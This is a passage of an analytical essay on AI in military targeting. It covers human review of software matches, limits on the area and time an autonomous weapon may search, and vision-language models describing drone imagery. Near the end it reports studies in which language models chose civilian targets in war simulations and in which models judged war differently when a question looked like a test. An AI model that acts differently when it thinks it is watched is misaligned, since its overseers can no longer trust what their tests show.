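An officer defending a ship against a missile doesn't have time to read seven lines about it, and if a launcher drives away while someone studies a report, it may later fire on a town. Armed forces also want this software because it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Short outputs also help because a tired officer may overlook the one important warning on a crowded screen.

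Fuller outputs may take less time to use than this suggests. The students in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment decided in 10.7 seconds with the fuller explanation, instead of 11.7. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, most studies find that extra information speeds decisions up or makes no difference. But the students in the experiment also became more inclined to agree with the software, so they may have saved some of that time by checking less.

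Hurrying people more clearly reduces their accuracy. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 90.4 per cent of responses were correct under low time pressure but 83.7 per cent under high pressure, mostly because people missed more of the items they were looking for. False alarms also rose, by about four percentage points.

When staff choose targets in advance, careful reading mainly requires enough people. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Spending five minutes on each would take about 83 hours, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. If the software proposed ten candidates for every target struck, reviewing them all would take about 105 people. An army might not want to spare that many trained analysts, but that would be its own staffing decision, not a limit imposed by the enemy.

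A moving launcher leaves less room for delay, because adding staff can't make up the lost time. One compromise is a short display that shows the label, the most likely alternative and any item outside normal limits, such as an old image or an untested kind of camouflage. The rest would be available on request. But people might treat the absence of a warning as proof that all is well, as some of Central Command's staff may have done with Maven. The display could reduce this risk by always showing the age of the data and listing any checks that nobody has made.

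*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined a different compromise, letting operators choose how much explanation to see. The idea is that people may value fuller information more if they have asked for it. But an operator who is confident in a wrong label has little reason to ask. For strikes near houses, it may be safer to require the full report whenever there is time to read it.

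### How could an inspector tell that the review is real?

Reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of whether they think for themselves than their own answers to that question. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, in a study of 17 military aviators, notes that it is unclear how closely people's stated trust in automation matches their use of it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, for example, infers trust from whether people accepted, rejected or ignored a machine's recommendations.

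The rate at which reviewers reject matches can mislead because it doesn't show whether the rejected matches were wrong. Suppose an inspector mixes 200 test cases with known answers into two reviewers' normal work, and the software is right in 180 of them. Each reviewer rejects 20 matches. The first rejects 16 of the 20 wrong matches and four right ones, while the second rejects two wrong matches and 18 right ones. Their rejection rates are identical, but the second reviewer would have done as well by rejecting every tenth match without looking. The inspector therefore needs to sort the results into four groups, as Kahn and colleagues meant to: wrong advice followed, wrong advice rejected, right advice followed and right advice rejected.

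Time per decision is also informative, especially how it varies. The students took about 12 seconds when the software was less confident and 10.3 when it was more confident, which suggests that they responded to the warning. A reviewer who spends the same few seconds on an exposed launcher and on a shape under a net probably isn't examining either closely. Some decision times are too short for any real review. One officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, which isn't long enough to watch a one-minute video, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

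Reviewers also need access to the raw data. An inspector could use system logs to check how often they open the original video, look up the age of a report or ask for another drone pass, and whether such a request has ever delayed a strike. Access makes little difference if the weapon is already on its way. How superiors treat refusals also matters, because a reviewer who is always overruled will probably stop refusing.

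Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. In a study of meal planning, similar measures reduced misplaced trust in AI. Recording an independent answer first may not be enough, since Holbrook's participants did that and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. But the recorded answers help show how much reviewers contribute. If reviewers nearly always switch to the machine's answer after a disagreement, including in test cases where the machine is wrong, they are contributing very little.

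All of these figures become less useful once a unit has to meet a goal for them. Officers told to reject at least 5 per cent of matches can refuse the blurriest pictures, and officers told to spend a minute on each match can leave the screen open while they do something else. Hidden test cases are harder to pass without careful review, if reviewers can't tell them from real ones and the inspector doesn't work for the commander who wants the strikes approved.

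## Can limits on area and time replace judgment about each strike?

Hidden test cases can show whether people review each match carefully, but nobody sees an autonomous weapon's matches when it is out of contact. The commander still decides where and for how long the weapon may search, and how many times it may strike. If those limits confine the weapon to an area that is free of civilians and likely to stay that way, one judgment at activation might hold for every strike. Sari doubts that the law lets commanders finish their assessment so early. Even if he is right, the limits still affect how many civilians come within the weapon's reach.

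### Three versions of the idea

In their 2020 study for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, area, running time and effects, and allow people to switch it off. Controls on the environment keep civilians out, or confine the weapon to places where there are none. Controls through human-machine interaction let an operator supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining all three, so that the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects. None of these controls depends on a particular technology, so the same rules could cover future weapons.

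The ICRC wants a treaty to make such limits compulsory. The treaty would restrict how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it makes, and would allow its use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. An operator would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. A weapon that didn't allow this would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that switched it off once it no longer served its military purpose.

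The American version is a policy, which the Pentagon can change by itself. Directive 3000.09, currently the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make a weapon complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Commanders choose the limits, and the directive doesn't require civilians to be absent. It also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that phrase doesn't mean constant control, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

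The directive's 2023 text replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) found that it had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of decisions for officials and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active part in drone attacks, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period has passed, but no new version appears to be public.

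### Mines, cluster munitions and zones at sea

States have written limits like these into treaties for more than a century. A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after their users lost control of them. In 1996, a CCW protocol required fences, monitoring and other measures around certain landmines, and limited how long some of them could work. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs called submunitions over an area, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

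Critics of this approach also draw their best evidence from the history of landmines. A year after the 1996 protocol, most states decided that fences and timers were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and banned them. But many of those mines had remained active for years after the soldiers left, whereas a drone runs out of fuel within hours. The comparison therefore supports firm time limits more than it supports relying on fences.

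Navies have used declared zones in a similar way. During the Falklands War in 1982, Britain announced an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands and warned that it might attack ships and aircraft inside. Such a warning can persuade neutral ships to stay away, but the *San Remo Manual* (1994), an expert restatement of the law of war at sea, holds that declaring a zone doesn't release a force from its ordinary duties. Similarly, an order to leave a village can reduce the number of civilians there, but people who stay, perhaps because they are ill or never heard the order, are still civilians, and being inside the boundary doesn't make them targets.

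### How exposure grows with area and time

A simple model shows how much the limits matter. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at a steady rate, r, per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time T, the expected number is r × A × T. If the vehicles arrive independently of one another, the chance that at least one enters is

1 − e^(−r × A × T)

where e is about 2.718. To find the chance that the software wrongly identifies at least one of them as a target, multiply the exponent by the share of vehicles that it gets wrong. In the table, vehicles enter at 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, the area is 10 square kilometres and the software misidentifies 5 per cent of them. All three figures are invented.

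| | One hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian vehicles | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance that at least one enters | 18% | 70% |
| Chance of at least one wrong identification | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The second row matters for proportionality and the third for distinction. Software that correctly ignores a passing car does not protect the people in it if the weapon then hits a real launcher next to it.

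A commander who wants to keep the chance of a wrong identification to 1 per cent must limit area multiplied by time to about ten square kilometre-hours, which could mean ten square kilometres for one hour or one square kilometre for ten hours. In the model, these are equally safe, but the second is probably riskier because traffic forecasts are less reliable ten hours ahead than for the next hour.

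Dividing the time into shorter activations helps only if someone looks at the area between one activation and the next. Six one-hour activations in a row, with no new information, carry the same 5.8 per cent risk as a single six-hour activation.

### When people flee or a road reopens

The model assumes that the area is empty at the start, traffic stays steady, vehicles arrive independently and the software is equally reliable for all of them. War can make each of these assumptions false, and an attack may itself cause people to flee.

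Suppose a road reopens after two hours and traffic rises tenfold. The expected number of civilian vehicles over six hours rises from 1.2 to 8.4, and the chance of at least one wrong identification is 34 per cent. If the commander had to check the road and reactivate the weapon every hour, the weapon would stop by the end of the third hour. The chance of a wrong identification by then would be about 11 per cent, which is still well above the forecast but about a third of the risk from leaving the weapon active for all six hours.

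The risk is different when people flee together. If the same number of vehicles arrive on average, but in convoys of 20, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that any will arrive in six hours. But if a convoy does arrive, the software may make the same mistake about many of its cars, because cars piled with mattresses and furniture may all look unlike the cars in its training pictures, and the 5 per cent error rate would then be wrong too.

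A limit on the number of strikes matters most here. A weapon with one warhead can destroy only one car in the convoy, but a swarm of 20 might attack every car before an operator notices the error. The ICRC also doubts that a commander can foresee the effects of a complex swarm, whose members may interact in ways that nobody planned.

### Sea, desert, front line and city

The same limits on area and time protect civilians much better in some places than in others. The next table keeps the area at ten square kilometres, the time at one hour and the error rate at 5 per cent, and changes only the rate at which civilian vehicles or vessels enter the area. These rates are invented.

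| Place | Arrivals per square kilometre per hour | Chance of at least one wrong identification | What could upset the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.0001 | 0.005% | A fishing boat or a ship off its usual route |
| Desert | 0.001 | 0.05% | Herders, smugglers or refugees on a track |
| Front line | 0.02 | 1.0% | An evacuation, medical teams or residents who stayed |
| City | 5 | 92% | Almost anything, including a shop opening |

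At sea, a weapon could search 1,000 square kilometres for an hour with a 0.5 per cent chance of a wrong identification, half the risk of searching ten square kilometres at the front. Ships also have few places to hide, so a force can more easily check that the area is clear. Desert traffic may be as rare on average, but much of it keeps to a few tracks and wells, so the average understates the risk if the weapon's area includes one of them.

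Front lines are the hardest areas to judge. They can look empty because most residents have left, but those who remain may be indoors and may come out suddenly. There may also be ambulances and surrendering soldiers, which a count of civilian vehicles leaves out. A ceasefire or a breakthrough may mean that a limit set that morning is no longer reasonable.

A commander would have to confine the weapon to a square 200 metres on each side for an hour, or to one square kilometre for less than two and a half minutes, to reduce the city's risk to 1 per cent. Someone who knows such a small area well enough to vouch for it has almost chosen the target personally. In a city, limits tight enough to be safe would leave little for an autonomous weapon to do. Such limits also wouldn't account for people indoors or for damage to a water main that serves the next district.

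### Old information and broken links

Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander judged the tanks as a group in one location, and a boundary on the map doesn't show which tanks came from that group.

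Old information also makes it harder to keep the limits tight. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be up to ten kilometres away after 20 minutes, so a search that included every possible position would cover 314 square kilometres. At the front-line rate of traffic, searching an area that size for an hour would carry a 27 per cent chance of a wrong identification. If the information were only ten minutes old, the area would shrink to 79 square kilometres and the chance to about 8 per cent. A commander could keep the area small instead, but many of the tanks might no longer be in it.

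The usual answer to these problems is supervision. An operator who sees a convoy entering the area can stop the weapon, whatever the forecast was. If the operator caught half the wrong identifications in time, the six-hour risk in the worked example would fall from 5.8 to 3.0 per cent, about the same reduction as cutting the time to three hours. Some weapons already operate under closer control than their design requires. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

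But supervision is useful only while the link works, and armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam links. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, can operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. A force could program its weapons to stop when they lose contact, but an enemy could then protect a launcher with a jammer. A compromise would let the weapon continue for a short time and then shut down, much as the 1907 rule on drifting mines allowed an hour. The acceptable time depends on the traffic. An extra hour adds about a 1 per cent chance of a wrong identification on the quiet front line, but nearly 10 per cent once the road has reopened.

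Automatic shutdown can fail too, and the ICRC says that having it doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a force has two autonomous weapons and only one lets an operator intervene quickly, the duty may require the force to choose that one.

Armed forces may not supervise these weapons as carefully as the proposals assume. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a congressional audit of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, though the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, also warns that the speed of future warfare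 may require "completely autonomous systems", although a Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

### Choosing the limits and valuing the target

Limits on area and time largely move human judgment to an earlier point rather than replace it. As with a decision threshold, someone still has to choose how much risk is acceptable. The estimate of traffic also depends on which roads the analysts counted and when they last looked. But judging a place in advance has some advantages over giving a soldier ten seconds to assess a blurred vehicle. Staff have time to study the place and ask people who know it, and an investigator can later compare their forecast with what happened.

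Limits on area and time can control how many civilians are likely to come within reach of the weapon, but they can't establish the value of the particular target it finds. The ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. A launcher that threatens a town in the morning may have no rockets left by the afternoon, even though it is still within the approved area and hours.

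This would matter less for proportionality if the area really contained no civilians or civilian property. But on the front line in the example, there is an 18 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle will enter within an hour. A commander could assume that the weapon will find the least valuable launcher in the area, and activate the weapon only if even that launcher would justify the risk. This rule would probably work at sea or in a desert, where the risk is very small, but it would rule out many attacks near the village. It also doesn't deal well with wrecks, because neither a smaller area nor a shorter window helps the weapon recognise which launchers still work.

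## Do models that reason about images remove the line between perception and judgment?

An analyst who looks at a picture of a burnt-out launcher can usually tell that it no longer works and explain why. A classifier trained on a fixed list of objects will probably just label it a launcher. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question in ordinary language and answers in words, without being limited to a fixed list. *Investigating Vision-Language Model for Point Cloud-based Vehicle Classification* (2025) lists describing images and answering questions about spatial relationships among the uses of these models. An operator could ask one whether the launcher looks usable, or what the people near it are doing.

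Dividing perception from judgment works best if the machine only names objects. A description of what people are doing goes beyond that, because it usually includes a guess about their reasons.

### How a picture becomes a sentence

The software typically cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same with the words of the question. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, describe how their models combine image and text into a single sequence of embeddings and generate the answer one word at a time. In simplified notation, with I for the image, S for the instruction and y₁ to yₖ for the words of the answer,

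P(answer) = P(y₁ | I, S) × P(y₂ | y₁, I, S) × … × P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, I, S)

Each new word therefore depends on the picture, the instruction and the words before it.

Suppose a drone films twenty men in a yard beside a barn at dusk, with several vehicles and three long, thin shapes, and the model gives a probability of 0.55 to beginning its description with "armed" and 0.45 to beginning with something harmless. If the software always picks the likelier word, the sentence begins "Armed men", and "gathering beside military vehicles" then fits better than "arriving for a wedding". The officer reads a sentence that shows no uncertainty and can't see that its first word was only slightly more likely than a harmless one.

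Both descriptions can fit the same pixels, and where nearly all men own rifles, as Heller noted of Yemen, both could be true. But "gathering" beside "armed" suggests a shared hostile purpose, which the image does not show. Human analysts make similar inferences, as they did in Kabul when they decided that a carefully loaded package was explosives. A commander can at least ask an analyst what she saw. A model can also generate an answer to that question, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the original description.

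Software can also report the probability of each word in a description, and Basak and colleagues suggest using these probabilities as estimates of confidence. But the probability that "armed" comes next isn't necessarily the probability that the men have weapons, so word probabilities need the same calibration checks as a classifier's scores.

### Target categories made of words

Models can now use written descriptions for some recognition tasks that once required thousands of labelled pictures. In *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chang and Chen (2025) present a civilian system that describes a car in words, looks for similar entries in a database of written descriptions and infers the make and model. Users can add a new car by writing an entry for it, without large-scale retraining. The system improved recognition by nearly 20 per cent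 over a standard image-text model.

An army could add an unfamiliar launcher in the same way, perhaps within an hour. It could also change who or what counts as a target by editing a sentence.

| Instruction | What else might match | What the wording has decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Find launchers of this type" | Wrecks and captured vehicles | Appearance is enough |
| "Find vehicles that could fire rockets" | A farm lorry with a flat bed | Capability matters more than military design |
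| "Find vehicles supporting the rocket unit" | A water lorry or an ambulance | Support makes a vehicle a target |
| "Find people acting like a rocket crew" | Farmers unloading pipes | Behaviour can establish a person's status |

Commanders have always made choices like these when they set a category's boundaries. But changing a trained classifier takes new labels and tests, which give other people time to object. An operator can give a reasoning model a new instruction in seconds, and the model will apply a word like "supporting" according to patterns from its training, which may not match the law. An army could reduce this risk by treating such instructions like rules of engagement, with a legal review before use and a record of every change.

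Even a precise description can omit legally important facts. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs radar images of vehicles with short captions. The captions for the T-62 and the T-72 differ only in the name, and both describe "a tracked medium main battle tank". They cover how the vehicle moves and what it is for, but not who owns it or whether it still works.

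### Tests on pictures

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on military vehicles. Two of the co-authors were from the US Army's research laboratory. A separate detector first found each vehicle and cropped the picture, and the model then named what was in the crop. One set contained 2,595 pictures of eight classes of vehicle. At one kilometre, the three best models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were right 64 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the instruction. Between three and five kilometres, they were right 28 to 36 per cent of the time.

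At two kilometres, telling GPT-4o to describe the vehicle's features before choosing from a list raised its accuracy from 67 to 73 per cent. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Vision, a smaller model, from 54 to 42 per cent.

Newer models are also sensitive in this way. In everyday tasks about using tools, *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports that one intervention, chosen before the test, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 64 to 73 per cent and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 37. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 50 questions, so the exact changes are uncertain. Still, an army that found the best wording for one model would need to retest it before using it with another.

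Asking a model to explain its answer can correct a mistake or make it more persuasive. One model in the vehicle test first labelled an armoured personnel carrier in a thermal picture a tank, then identified it correctly after describing the vehicle's features. But GPT-4o labelled a tank in simulated rain a boat, citing a "curved hull" and the surrounding water. The researchers had generated those test pictures to look like desert, so there was probably no water. Someone who read only the explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

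Overhead images cause further problems. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that when commercial models were asked to draw a box around an object described in words, the overlap with the correct box was typically below 15 per cent of the two boxes' combined area. The paper's own model, which is specialised for overhead imagery, reached at least 75 per cent overlap with 68 per cent of its boxes on one set of images, so the weakness isn't inherent in the technology. It still matters for checking, because a model has to mark the right vehicle to show a reviewer which one it is describing.

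*GroundCount* (2026) also finds systematic counting errors in leading models, using a benchmark of 16,844 images. Some of the benchmark's questions include a false written description of the image, which makes it a useful test for targeting, where images often come with a file. A model given an image of the school in Minab and a note calling the school a Revolutionary Guard facility would process both together, and the note could affect how the model described the image.

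### Invented objects

A model's description of a picture can include things that aren't in it, which researchers call hallucination. Basak and colleagues worked with drone pictures whose descriptions human annotators had checked for unsupported words. They report that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were effective at finding such words for ordinary pictures but did poorly on aerial ones. Their method uses a small model trained on aerial examples to find unsupported words and a second model to rewrite the description. It reduced the proportion of invented objects among those mentioned by about 61 per cent. If 20 of every 100 objects in the original descriptions had been invented, roughly eight of every 100 would be invented after rewriting.

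*Landsat30-AU* (2025) explains how researchers calculate this share for satellite images. Software extracts the objects named in a description, sorts them into 43 categories and compares them with a list of what is there. This can catch an invented lorry, but it can't check a claim about motive. Basak and colleagues also look for unsupported actions and relationships, which is closer to what targeting needs. But if the picture doesn't show why the men have come, an annotator can only mark "preparing an attack" as unsupported, not establish what they were doing.

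None of these studies gives an error rate for the newest flagship models on military drone video. Newer models may no longer make the mistakes GPT-4o made in early 2025, but better results on ordinary pictures wouldn't show that they have stopped making them on aerial images.

### Red lines and grey zones

Other researchers have tested what models choose when told what the target is. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each one, the same model played six invented countries over 14 turns. Every country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

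| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Random choice would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Perception played no part in these errors, because the list named the targets in plain words. A model that chose "refugee camp" made an indefensible choice from correct information.

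Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian strike a casualty figure based on the average of three historical cases. The figures ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average casualty figure for these strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that short tests may miss some of the danger. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, so their number is harder to interpret.

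Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that more tests should vary the wording of the prompts. The study has no human comparison, so nobody knows how often officers would choose civilian targets in the same game. The only statistically clear difference in civilian-strike rates was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

No one appears to have published a rerun of this benchmark with newer models, but other tests cover some of them. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models written scenarios based on 136 conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where it applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Across all nine, disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations.

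These scores measure agreement with a checklist in which three military lawyers turned proportionality into items that software could mark, although Statman and colleagues found that experts differed tenfold on how many deaths were acceptable. Three of the nine language models being tested also did the marking. In a check on 27 scenarios, each of the three matched human experts between 85 and 93 per cent of the time. Their error rates were therefore at least about as high as the best model's violation rate, though a majority vote among them may have removed some mistakes.

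Models had more trouble with missing facts than with the law itself. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a separate measure of the quality of military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.52 when they removed 60 per cent. Contradictory reports had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.48 at the 40 per cent level. When the text no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, models often just compared the numbers instead of asking for more information or becoming more cautious.

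*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered more than 93 per cent of questions correctly in most categories of military rules. They did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. GPT-4o chose civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's simulations, despite doing well on most categories of rules.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to behaviour in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) covers 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and reports the effect its title describes. Alignment here is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. If a model answers differently when a question looks like a test, good test results may not carry over to use in a headquarters.

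### General-purpose models in Maven

American targeting software already uses general-purpose models, but published accounts leave their exact role unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven finds objects in imagery using image-recognition algorithms trained on millions of labelled pictures. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Mail.ru's *WP*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, says the Pentagon began adding Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 and used it to identify possible targets, follow logistics and summarise intelligence. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran.

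These accounts don't show whether Claude examined the pictures or worked from labels and reports that people and other software had produced. If it worked from labels and reports, it couldn't have noticed that a box was around the wrong vehicle. If it examined the pictures, it may have made the kinds of mistakes described above.

Maven had more than 20,000 active users in the spring of 2026. A Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

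By then, the Pentagon had replaced Claude in Maven. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting use of its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of American citizens. The Pentagon wanted the software available for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and is now fighting the company in court. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta had earlier removed bans on military use from their policies.

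Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Neither remark is evidence of how often the models are right about a target. Changing the model can change the advice. In Drinkall's simulations, switching from Gemini-2.5 to LLaMA-3.1 nearly quadrupled civilian strikes under identical conditions. A force that changes models should therefore repeat its tests, even if the interface looks the same.

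Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reports that the Pentagon also plans to train models on classified surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, after a trial with unclassified data such as satellite images. This training could make the models more accurate on military images, but it could also teach them the mistakes in those reports, and outsiders would find the models harder to test.

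### Should the division move?

The WARBENCH scores could be taken as evidence that machines can now share the contextual judgment. A model can compare a plan with every rule it has learned and won't skip one because it is tired. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned about 90 per cent of the legal constraints that applied. If a legal adviser also misses one constraint in ten, and their misses are independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

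That is a good argument for using a model to check a human plan, but a weaker one for letting a model approve a plan, even leaving aside the view that a person should decide on principle. The scenarios provided the facts in writing, while in a real attack someone has to establish them first. Experts had also decided in advance, in their checklists, how much harm was excessive.

The stronger conclusion from these tests is that perception has become harder to check. A tester can compare the label "launcher" with what was actually there and count the errors. "Armed men gathering beside military vehicles" contains at least three claims, about weapons, purpose and vehicles, and one may be wrong while the others are right. If the same model then assesses whether an attack is lawful, it will probably base that assessment on its own mistake. A second model that reads only the description can't correct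 the mistake either, because the description doesn't mention that the people are wedding guests.

People therefore need the picture as well as the sentence, with each claim linked to the part of the image that supports it. They also need the exact instruction, since different wording might have produced a different answer. Software could help by putting the question to the model in several ways and alerting a person to look when the answers conflict, as when "Are these men armed?" produces "yes" but "What are they carrying?" produces "drums". Agreement would be less informative, because every version of the question relies on the same blurred pixels.

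All this takes time. Tom's Hardware cites a senior American intelligence official who said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people did nothing but review them, each recommendation would get 72 seconds. That may be enough time to glance at a picture, but not to find out whether there is a wedding in the village.

The safest use of these models at present may be to let them flag problems with a target but not approve it. A mistaken warning then causes some delay, and a missed problem leaves the decision as it would have been without the model. This works only if officers don't treat the absence of a warning as approval.
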